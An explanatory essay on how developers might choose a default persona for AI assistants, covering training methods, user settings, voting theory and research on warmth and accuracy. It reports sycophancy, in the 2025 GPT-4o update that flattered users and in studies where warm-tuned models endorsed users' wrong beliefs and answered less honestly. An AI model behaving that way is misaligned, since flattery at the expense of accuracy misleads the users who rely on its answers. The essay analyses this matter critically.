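# How to choose one default persona for an AI assistant when its users disagree

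## What a default persona is and why someone must choose it

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Every answer has some manner. It is long or short, formal or chatty, and it states an unwelcome point outright or leads up to it gently. The default persona is the manner and character that an assistant shows to someone who has changed no settings and given no instructions about style. Each adjustable feature of a persona, such as warmth, length, formality or directness, is called a trait.

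Suppose a job applicant pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. The letter has two spelling mistakes, is two pages long when the advert asks for one, and repeats the CV in its second paragraph. An assistant could tell the applicant this in at least three ways.

- Bluntly: "No. Fix the two spelling mistakes, cut it to the one page the advert asks for, and drop the second paragraph, which repeats your CV."
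- Warmly: "Job applications are a slog, so well done for getting this far! Before you send it, I'd fix two spelling mistakes, bring it down to the one page they ask for, and let go of the second paragraph, since your CV already covers it."
- Neutrally: "The letter is not ready to send. It contains two spelling mistakes, exceeds the advert's one-page limit by a page, and repeats the CV in its second paragraph."

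All three answers give the applicant the same information. But someone on a tenth rejection may find the first brutal, someone with ten minutes until the deadline may find the second a waste of time, and some people will find the third impersonal and bureaucratic. The assistant has to answer before it is clear which of these people is asking.

### How a default comes about

Developers shape the default with three main tools. The first is preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer in comparisons. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same request. The developer fits a scoring function to those picks, then trains the model to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to pick the friendlier of two equally correct answers, the model gets friendlier, even if nobody intended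 that.

Developers also write down how the model should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in a constitution for Claude. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025), the company starts from the Model Spec's principles and teaches its models to apply them, partly by using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic writes that the document has "a crucial role" in training, but concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

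The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, and it can set the tone directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, has a menu of "output styles" that change the system prompt. According to Anthropic, the style labelled Default is the existing system prompt, so a programmer who doesn't choose a style gets the text Anthropic chose.

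Developers have only loose control over the default persona they produce. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, to make its default personality "more intuitive and effective". The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

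### Why there is no neutral way out

A model will write in some manner even if its developer doesn't choose one. A model that has only learned to predict text, with no preference training, guidelines or system prompt, still writes in some register, which it picks up from the mix of text it was trained on and from the wording of the request.

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's personalities describes Default as "clear and neutral", but its sample answers are friendly, colloquial and a little jokey. When a user wants a space-themed text adventure, Default promises a "one-file space romp" and adds a rocket emoji. When a user asks whether ants farm fungi, Default describes some of them as "basically tiny mushroom farmers". When a user worries that someone read a message an hour ago and has not replied, Default reassures them that such spiralling is normal, while the Efficient personality replies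 that the user is "assuming intent from silence". Plenty of people would prefer Default's reply, but "neutral" seems to mean mainly that Default falls in the middle of the personalities OpenAI offers.

Making the default plainer does not solve the problem, because some people dislike plainness. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o, then brought it back after protests. Users also complained that GPT-5 felt cold, and OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", according to ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025). In November, OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant, ChatGPT's most used model, as warmer by default. GPT-5.2 followed in December with a more professional tone, and some users objected to that too, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

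Complaints are a poor measure of opinion because they show that some users disliked each manner but not how many, and satisfied users seldom post about an assistant's tone. Still, users objected to both the warm and the plain manner within eight months, which is enough to argue that no persona is a neutral choice.

### What OpenAI has said about one default for everyone

OpenAI publicly acknowledged this problem in its April 2025 account of the GPT-4o failure, writing that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, across every culture, "a single default can't capture every preference." It promised more ways for users to adjust the assistant. It also said it was exploring how to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the default, in the hope of better reflecting different cultural values. Only the second remedy would change the default itself, since more settings help users move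 away from it.

Seven months later, when OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users, its head of applications, Fidji Simo, described the disagreement in more detail in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. Simo reported from OpenAI's user research that some people want extremely direct and neutral answers, while others want empathy and conversation. Simo wrote that most people need both from a single assistant that adapts to the subject, with more empathy on health or relationships and more directness on search and copywriting.

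If that is right, the default to choose is a policy that sets a manner for each kind of request, rather than a single tone. Some of the apparent disagreement then goes away, since the same person may want sympathy about a break-up and just the time when asking about a train. But two people can ask the same question about the same biopsy result and want opposite manners, so someone still has to decide how gently the assistant should answer medical questions when it can't yet tell which manner a user wants. Simo gives no figures for the research, and the essay accompanied a product launch, so "most" is OpenAI's impression of data that outsiders cannot check.

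Commenters on the essay differed roughly as Simo describes. One had come to see ChatGPT as something like a friend and hoped OpenAI would let adults decide how to relate to it. Another wanted consistency from tools and pushback from people, and found that a model's pushback could become paternalistic mid-task.

### What users can change

ChatGPT has the most elaborate controls. Users can select a preset, which is a ready-made alternative persona. In September 2026, OpenAI listed six presets besides Default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. A preset changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. It also doesn't necessarily affect what ChatGPT makes. For example, someone who has selected Friendly and asks for code to calculate shipping costs gets ordinary code.

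Users can also adjust single traits. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a help page current at the start of December 2026, covers warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for tips on preparing for a job interview. With More warmth, the answer opens with "You've got this"; with Less, its tone is flat and it recommends researching the company and practising answers. OpenAI says that turning warmth down should not change an answer's length or completeness. There is no separate control for directness, so a user who wants more of it has to pick a preset such as Candid or Efficient, or ask for it in words.

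Custom instructions let users describe the manner they want in free text that applies across chats. Simo admitted that they had not always worked. Users banned em dashes and got them anyway, or defined a personality that drifted during the conversation. OpenAI said GPT-5.1 would follow such instructions more reliably. Memory, the information ChatGPT keeps from earlier chats, also affects the manner. For example, a saved preference for serious replies can override a playful preset. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that OpenAI gave memory a larger role in May 2026. The new default model draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. Paying users on the web get this first.

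Anthropic has moved away from presets. Its notice *Styles are moving to skills*, from the first half of 2026, announces the removal of Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles. Styles that users wrote themselves become "skills", packaged instructions that a user calls up with a typed command, and these are off by default. Anthropic suggests that users who don't want to use skills describe the tone they want in "Instructions for Claude", which apply to every conversation on the account, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. Users can also write separate instructions for a single project.

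Gemini users, too, can adjust the assistant in large part through written instructions. The Gemini app lets them write their own instructions and manage how the assistant uses past chats. Gemini uses past chats by default, even for people who decline Google's wider personalisation feature, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software keeps a separate list of up to 1,000 instructions, which can include a preferred tone. In September 2026 Google offered that list only in the United States and in English. Users who switch it off get "standard responses", meaning the default, according to Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*. Google may also add trait controls for speech. Pal (2026) reported in *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds*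 that in July 2026 Google was testing settings for the warmth, formality, energy and speed of Gemini's voice.

### Why settings leave the question open

Simo argued that millions of different versions of ChatGPT would be "far better than us deciding" how one should sound for everyone. That is a fair description for people who customise, but few people ever change a setting, so most users get what OpenAI decided. So does every newcomer, because the assistant has no memory of them in a first conversation. A developer could make each new user pick a persona before starting, but it would still have to word the question, order the options and decide what happens when people skip it.

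ChatGPT's More and Less warmth settings are relative to OpenAI's default, so changing that default probably also affects the people who adjusted it. In May 2026, an update that changed the default, including by using fewer emojis, went to all ChatGPT users, though paying customers could keep the previous model for three months.

Presets change too. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that ChatGPT offered presets called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd before GPT-5.1. In November 2025 Simo listed seven presets, including "nerdy", which is not on the September 2026 list. Claude's Formal style has also been removed, so anyone who relied on it gets the default unless they set up a replacement.

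Sometimes one person chooses the assistant's persona for others. Anthropic lets the owner of an organisation's account write up to 3,000 characters of instructions that are added to every message the organisation's members send. An employer who uses them to ask for terse answers chooses for the whole staff, as a developer who sets a default persona chooses for a larger group of users.

### The default as a collective choice

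Social choice theory, a field shared by economics, political theory and mathematics, is about making one decision that binds many people who want different things. A social choice problem has three elements, all of which affect the outcome: a population whose preferences count, a set of options, and a rule that turns the preferences into one result. The population could be 100 imaginary users, for instance, and the options could be the three manners from the cover-letter example.

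| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | blunt | neutral | warm |
| 35 | warm | neutral | blunt |
| 25 | neutral | warm | blunt |

The default can change even when no user's taste does. If the persona with the most first choices wins, the default is blunt, with 40. But 60 of the 100 users prefer neutral to blunt, and 65 prefer neutral to warm, so neutral wins under a rule based on head-to-head contests. If neutral isn't an option, warm beats blunt by 60 to 40. With all three options available, if the 40 who prefer blunt each write twice as many messages as the other users, and the developer counts feedback by message instead of by person, they cast 80 of 140 votes and blunt wins under either rule.

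A developer who trains on thumbs-up clicks has already fixed all three elements, whether or not the developer thinks of the process as a vote. The population is the people who click, the options are the answers the model happened to produce, and the rule is how training uses the clicks.

The comparison with an election has limits. Users who dislike the default persona can change it if they find the right setting, but voters can't opt out of a tax law. A majority also probably shouldn't get everything it would vote for. Simo gives the example of a wife who could edit her husband's traits. She might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which Simo says would be a bad idea.

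The developer must first decide which traits and which candidate personas are open to choice. The next step is to decide whose preferences count, how to learn them, and how to combine them, including what happens to disagreement in preference training. The developer then has to allow for people who never change a setting, and decide how much weight to give cultural norms of directness and politeness and whether one default can serve the whole world. Finally, the developer has to test the result on the people who will use it.

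## Deciding which traits and which candidates are open to choice

Before anyone votes on a default persona, the developer has to decide which traits the vote can change. It can cover matters of taste, such as length, formality, warmth, emoji and directness, but should not cover truthfulness, safety or lawfulness. If 60% of users would rather hear that their cover letters are perfect, an assistant that followed the majority would mislead an applicant whose letter has two spelling mistakes, and the applicant might send it uncorrected.

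A rough test is whether a reader could get the same facts and advice from either of two answers. The blunt, warm and neutral replies to the job applicant pass. A fourth reply that praised the letter and left out the spelling mistakes would fail, so it should not be a candidate, even if many people would enjoy it. The test is harder to apply to length, because a 50-word answer has to omit something that a 300-word answer includes, and a warning about a drug interaction isn't padding just because most readers skip it. There is also a limit to how indirect an answer can be. If the hint about the spelling mistakes is so gentle that the applicant sends the letter unchanged, the assistant has failed to tell them.

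### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the levels from highest to lowest as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, and a higher level overrides a lower one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) places the hard rules at the top two levels, where neither users nor the companies that build on OpenAI's models can override them. Most of these rules are prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic or physical harm or breaking the law.

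The defaults come below them. Tone and style are guidelines, which context alone can change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are one level higher, and only an explicit instruction changes them, because OpenAI doesn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes".

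OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five core values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept and updated the ranking of instructions but dropped much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

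The missing style guidance does matter for the default persona. In February 2025 OpenAI described the default style in the Spec as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and in March 2026 it argued that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Someone who now finds ChatGPT too chatty has much less text to judge it against. Meanwhile, OpenAI is still changing ChatGPT's style. According to OpenAI's notes, as reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), on the day it published the revision it made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans or not signed in, but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

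Anthropic relies less on ranked rules than OpenAI does. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it reserves "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours and otherwise explains its reasons and asks for judgement. Anthropic grants that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but thinks they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Honesty is not one of the hard constraints, though Anthropic describes it as close to one. Both companies therefore treat truthfulness as much firmer than tone. An outsider can look up how firm a given rule is in OpenAI's ranking, but under Anthropic's approach usually has to argue for an answer from the stated reasons.

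Neither company wrote its document with a vote in mind, and the line between fixed and adjustable traits needs to be stricter for a vote. OpenAI's levels determine what one user may change in their own conversation. OpenAI says a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite the default against abuse, but that doesn't mean a majority may impose roasts on everyone else. Likewise, a user can explicitly ask for the best case for a theory they know to be false. People who lose a vote have made no such request, so a vote on the default should treat truthfulness as fixed.

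### The case against letting the developer draw it alone

Some traits are partly fixed and partly open to choice. In October 2025 OpenAI added a Root-level section on real-world ties, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. The aim is hard to object to, but the section stops users from deciding one part of warmth, which is how close an assistant may act towards a lonely user. People disagree about where companionship turns into dependence, and the commenter who saw ChatGPT as something like a friend would presumably draw that line elsewhere. OpenAI concedes that what counts as "helpful and safe" comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making", which is a good reason not to leave those decisions to one company's staff.

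The developer also has an interest in which traits are open to choice. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credits Anthropic with real transparency but points out that the constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and of the businesses that deploy Claude. A company that profits from longer chats might be tempted to classify an engaging manner as taste and an inconvenient one as a safety problem. OpenAI has promised not to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users, but outsiders have few ways to check.

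It is also not always clear who can change what is open to choice. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic doesn't specify who must approve changes to the document, but agrees that it is too early to make it hard to amend. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI also collects public input, which it said was part of the reason for several changes in September 2025, but its own staff decide what to accept.

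The developer should probably keep a veto. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, the injured person will sue the developer, not the voters, and a majority of users should not be able to vote away protections for people who don't use it. But the developer should not be able to use its veto quietly. It can publish the list of fixed requirements before the vote, give a reason for each, and let outsiders challenge any that seem to be a matter of taste.

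### Whether warmth can change without changing the facts

A vote on manner makes sense only if manner can change without changing substance. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that assumption in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models ranging from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned each of the five models, training it a little further on the rewritten replies, and compared the warm version with the original.

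On average, the five warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. Controlling for model and task, the average rise was 7.4 points, and errors increased by about 60% in relative terms. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but these averages are the better guide for plain questions. When a user said they were sad, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points.

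To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the claim a hoax, while a warm one may comment on how interesting coughing is.

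Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, instead of fine-tuning for it, produced similar but smaller and less consistent drops in accuracy.

In the main rebuttal, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue that the experiment lacked the obvious control of training on the same kind of conversations with unmodified replies. They ran this control on three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations. Llama-8B's score on the misconceptions test fell from 74% to 65% whether the replies were warm or unmodified. A DeepSeek model's score on school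 mathematics fell from 82% to 59% with warm replies and to 55% with unmodified ones. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between chatty training conversations and single factual questions, not to warmth.

This weakens the original finding for small models but doesn't refute it. If mismatched conversations fully explained the harm, the cold training should have done similar damage, and it didn't. The three models in that comparison were also much larger than any that Shi and colleagues trained. But a cold style is direct and concise, which may have offset some of the harm from fine-tuning. Neither team trained the larger models on unmodified replies, the comparison needed to settle the question.

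Shi and colleagues also found a drawback of warmth in their own data. They built two versions of a smaller training set matched to the test tasks. One used a warm tone throughout, while the other varied the tone: direct for mathematics, firm where a user might want flattery, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. They then measured honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicted its own stated beliefs.

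| Model | Honesty before training | Warm throughout | Tone varied by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three. The harm didn't extend to every test, since uniform warmth did no worse than the varied tone on misconceptions or medical exam questions. The result favours a default with a set manner for each kind of request, as Simo's account of what users want also suggested.

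All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *FIGS* (2026) covers eight recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary system prompt they were often sycophantic but rarely cold, and seven of the eight failed to acknowledge a user's feelings properly in at most 5.5% of the conversations that called for it. An instruction to prioritise accuracy cut sycophancy in every model but made seven of the eight significantly worse at acknowledging feelings, and about half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two of four models. So style and substance are still linked in current models, at least when a developer steers them by system prompt, and improving either can worsen the other.

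### Telling voters the price

People who vote for a warm default without knowing that it makes more medical mistakes haven't chosen to accept those mistakes. The developer should run every candidate persona through the same tests before the vote and show the results beside the sample answers. If the warm candidate gets 12 medical questions in 100 wrong and the neutral one 8, voters should see both numbers. They should also see how often each candidate brushes off someone in distress, because a persona tuned only for accuracy does this more often.

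Truthfulness is a fixed requirement, so a candidate that falls below a published minimum for accuracy shouldn't be on the ballot. Disclosing a large gap in accuracy to voters isn't enough. They should weigh differences in accuracy only among candidates that meet the minimum.

The developer has to measure these side effects on the model it will deploy, because they vary widely between models. For example, in tests by Shi and colleagues, a prompt asking for warmth everywhere cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62% but raised Llama-8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, probably because the longer prompt helped it reason. Standard exams can also fail to reveal a loss of accuracy. Four of the five warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained did about as well as their originals on general knowledge and mathematics, so the tests also need messages from users who are sad, wrong, or both.

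### Voting trait by trait or on whole personas

Once the requirements are fixed, the developer can hold a separate vote on each trait or ask people to choose between complete personas. Separate votes are much easier to run. ChatGPT's four trait controls have three positions each, so voters would answer four simple questions instead of choosing between 81 possible personas.

A persona can be unpopular even if each of its traits is popular. Suppose five people vote on whether answers should be short, be casual and include emoji.

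| Voter | Short? | Casual? | Emoji? | Traits on which the voter disagrees with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Ben | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Cara | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Dan | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Eve | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Result | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 | |

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the five wishes are 100, 010, 001, 111 and 111, and a majority vote on each trait gives 111. But Ana, Ben and Cara, three of the five people, disagree with that result on two of the three traits. This is Anscombe's paradox, which *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The opposite persona, 000, would beat 111 by three votes to two, as *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) shows for a case of the same size.

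The trait-by-trait result matches 9 of the 15 individual wishes, while 000 matches only 6, so it isn't absurd. Its total is high because Dan and Eve get everything they asked for, but it leaves few people mostly content. The paradox also depends on how much each trait matters to people. If Ana cares a lot about short answers and hardly at all about emoji, she may be happy with 111.

Either of two known conditions rules out the paradox. The first is that the majorities average at least three quarters across the traits, but in this example they are three fifths. The second, which *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) attributes to Laffond and Lainé, is that any two voters differ on less than about 41% of the traits. With three traits, this means no two voters can differ on more than one, but Ana and Ben differ on two. A developer can check both conditions from the ballots.

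If neither holds, *The Price of Majority Support* suggests looking at the personas that a majority of users agree with on most traits and choosing the one closest to the trait-by-trait result. In the example, dropping the emoji is enough, because Ana, Ben, Dan and Eve each agree with 110 on two of the three traits. But Cara now disagrees with all three, and dropping either of the other traits instead would have worked equally well for a different four users, so the developer would need a fair way to break the tie.

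Trait-by-trait voting also requires separable preferences, which means that what a person wants on one trait doesn't depend on how the others turn out. Preferences are often not separable. Suppose three people vote on jokes and on blunt criticism. One wants both, one wants only jokes, and one wants only bluntness. Each trait wins by two to one, so the persona gets both. But the two people who wanted only one trait may like this persona least of the four possible ones, because it might joke about their spelling.

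So separate votes are safe when preferences are separable and one of the two conditions holds. Emoji and headings might qualify, and people can probably judge them without knowing much about the rest of the persona. Warmth, directness and humour change each other's meaning, so people should judge them together in complete sample answers. A sensible compromise is to use trait votes to draft a few personas and then hold the deciding vote on those personas.

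### Who draws up the slate

A vote on whole personas needs a slate, which is the set of candidates people compare. Whoever draws up the slate can have as much influence as the voters. The example of the five people above shows how large this influence can be, assuming each person judges a persona by how many of its traits they agree with.

- Offered 111 or 110, they choose 111 by 3 to 2, since the two differ only in emoji.
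- Offered 110 or 000, they choose 110 by 2 to 1, with Ana and Ben indifferent.
- Offered 000 or 111, they choose 000 by 3 to 2.

A developer who knew these preferences could get any of the three personas elected by leaving the one that would beat it off the ballot, and every vote would be honest and correctly counted. Putting all three forward in successive head-to-head votes doesn't prevent this, because the one held back for the final round wins. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* cites a result that manipulating the order of separate trait votes is computationally hard for a chairperson. That difficulty gives little protection here, since a default persona may have only a handful of candidates and anyone can work out the best order on paper.

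Open nominations make it harder for the developer to leave out a strong rival to its own persona. Anyone could propose a persona as a short written instruction, and the developer would test it against the fixed requirements. There would be far too many proposals for one ballot, so a random sample of users could shorten the list, or each proposal could need a minimum number of supporters. Either method is better than leaving the choice to the team whose own persona is in the running. The existing default should also be on the ballot so that people can vote to keep it.

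The developer should publish the list of candidate personas before voting starts, with each persona's full instructions, test results, and answers to the same set of requests. It should also publish the nominations it rejected and explain why. Others can then spot missing options and near-duplicates, which can split support under some voting rules.

The candidates should also differ on known traits, so that the developer can tell why the winner won. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only for warmth, yet their warm models' answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against the originals' 877. In a vote between the two, people who just wanted shorter answers would have been counted as preferring warmth. Four candidates (warm and short, warm and long, plain and short, plain and long) would separate the two preferences, provided the developer measures both traits in the finished answers instead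 of relying on the instructions.

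## Deciding whose preferences count, and for how much

Once the slate is ready, the developer has to decide who votes on it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) would ideally take into account the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect. Since nobody can ask that many people, they suggest asking a representative sample, chosen much like a citizens' assembly. Alternatively, people could elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children, who can't easily express a preference, might need someone to speak for them.

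A sample has to represent some population, so the developer must first choose that population. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, point out that asking which preferences a model should follow also means asking whose. Developers typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people while serving hundreds of millions, a practice the paper calls the "tyranny of the crowdworker".

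### Five groups that could vote

Current users know the assistant from daily use, and the developer can easily reach them. But they also tolerate the existing default. People who found it unbearable may have left, so a vote among current users will tend to favour whatever drove the others away. Including people who stopped using the assistant in the past year would partly correct for this.

A company might give paying customers' preferences more weight because they fund the service, and without them it may not be able to offer a free version. They probably use the assistant more, too. But whether someone pays depends on their income as well as on how much the assistant matters to them, and paying customers already have some leverage because they can cancel.

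People who will start using the assistant later have a good claim to be counted. A newcomer gets the default persona unaltered, and in a fast-growing service next year's newcomers may outnumber this year's users. But somebody has to guess what they want. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions proxies as a way to represent future generations, which makes sense for decisions that are hard to undo. A developer can change a default persona next year, though, so it would do better to hold another vote then, when the newcomers can speak for themselves, than to appoint a proxy for them now. Current users' tastes also change, while a trained model, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, keeps following the preferences people had when the developer collected the data.

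Some people have a stake in an assistant's default persona even though they never use the assistant. A tenant may receive a letter that the landlord drafted with it, and a child may hear its answers read aloud. If millions of people pick up its phrasing, the assistant could also influence how they write to everyone else. The size of the stake depends on how much the default persona carries over into drafted text, which the developer can measure.

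The developer could also count only the users who won't change the default. Someone who switches to a terse preset on the first day loses a minute to a chatty default, while someone who never opens the settings gets chatty answers every time. This is the best argument for departing from a simple count of users, and it can justify a default that most users wouldn't choose. But the developer doesn't know in advance who will switch, and users may be wrong about whether they will.

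### Whether everyone affected should have a say

Democratic theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who should take part in a decision. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024) sets out three main answers. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only those whom a decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives a say to those subject to the decision, and the affinity principle gives one to those who share national, social or cultural ties.

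For a default persona, the all-affected principle would include the tenant. The all-subjected principle is harder to apply, because nobody has to obey a persona. The nearest equivalent to someone who must obey is probably an employee whose employer has fixed the assistant's instructions. The affinity principle would suggest a separate vote for each country or language community.

The all-affected principle has the most intuitive appeal. According to Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, it expresses a basic idea of what democracy is good for, which is giving people a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. People without that say are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can't control. A slightly stiff letter from a landlord probably doesn't affect a tenant's life significantly, but a default persona that made every rent reminder sound like a threat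 might.

Critics argue that the principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. The political theorist Robert Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision could affect, but that may be nearly everyone on Earth. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and that it leaves the principle unable to draw the boundary it was meant to draw. The circularity is less of a problem for a default persona, because the developer publishes the slate of candidates before choosing the voters. The developer can have each candidate draft the same 50 letters and check whether recipients would notice a difference. If they wouldn't, the choice between those candidates doesn't affect them through the letters.

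The political theorist Frederick Whelan, quoted in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, raises a deeper objection. He argues that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it can't settle who belongs to the group. Valentini's chapter also concludes that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle offers a solution for every case.

Accepting the all-affected principle doesn't require giving the tenant a vote. *Proximity Principle Adieu* points out that such principles only cover who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, and that we need separate principles to decide which matters those are. The tenant's main interest is to avoid receiving threatening or misleading letters, and the developer can protect that interest better with a fixed requirement than by giving the tenant one vote among hundreds of millions.

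Non-users still need some way to object. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts the general public among an AI system's stakeholders, and suggests that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators with enough technical expertise could represent it. For example, a tenants' association or a children's charity could comment on the slate and the fixed requirements. It seems reasonable for users to vote on the assistant's manner, and for people who only receive its results to be protected and heard.

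### How weights change the result

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, with 50 million in country P, 30 million in Q and 20 million in R, and they are choosing between a direct persona and an indirect one. Support for the direct persona is 60% in P (30 million people), 35% in Q (10.5 million) and 30% in R (6 million). That totals 46.5 million, less than half of all users, so the direct persona loses. But the developer could count the same opinions in other ways.

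| What gets one vote | P's share of votes | Q's share | R's share | Support for direct | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | 50% | 30% | 20% | 46.5% | Indirect |
| Each message, if people in P send three times as many | 75% | 15% | 10% | 53.25% | Direct |
| Each paying customer, if 10% pay in P, 2% in Q and 1% in R | 86.2% | 10.3% | 3.4% | 56.4% | Direct |
| Each country | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 41.7% | Indirect |

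The second and third rows assume that heavy users and paying customers have the same tastes as other people in their country. The winner changes to the direct persona once people in P send more than 1.7 times as many messages as people elsewhere, so the difference need not be threefold.

Counting each user once is the natural starting point. It satisfies a condition social choice theorists call anonymity, which means the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether this condition should always hold for AI, since some evaluators are more experienced and people who copy each other aren't giving independent opinions. Experience is a good reason for extra weight in judging whether an answer contains a medical error, but a poor one in judging how warm the answer should be, because a doctor has no special insight into what other people find comforting. Counting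 people also takes more care than counting accounts, since someone with a work account and a private one could vote twice.

Giving each country the same weight protects small countries from large ones, but it makes one person's opinion in R count as much as the opinions of 2.5 people in P. That is hard to justify for a product that people mostly use alone, though it might be defensible for deciding how a country's public services should address its citizens.

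The best case for counting messages is that heavy users have more at stake. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a criterion that weights each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects their interests compared with everyone else's. If heavy use means higher stakes, someone who reads 40 answers a day would count for more than someone who reads two a month. But the number of messages is a crude measure of stakes. One person may ask for 40 spreadsheet formulas and barely notice the tone, while another asks a single question about a biopsy result and remembers the answer for years. Emoji in the default may be a small pleasure for most readers but a constant nuisance to a blind user whose screen reader announces each one.

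Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed an alternative, which Angell and Huseby also discuss, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and may spread it over different decisions as they like. The blind user could put all of it on emoji and none on formality. The developer then doesn't have to judge whose stakes are high. This method suits separate votes on single traits but doesn't help much when there is only one vote, on whole personas.

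Even when every user gets an equal vote, some users' preferences can be measured less accurately than others'. Human feedback is expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to predict which answers people would prefer, and the predictions are better for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide a limited budget of human feedback among groups when this happens. They prove that a developer who maximises average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget would have covered every group's minimum. The developer can avoid this by using suitable weights.

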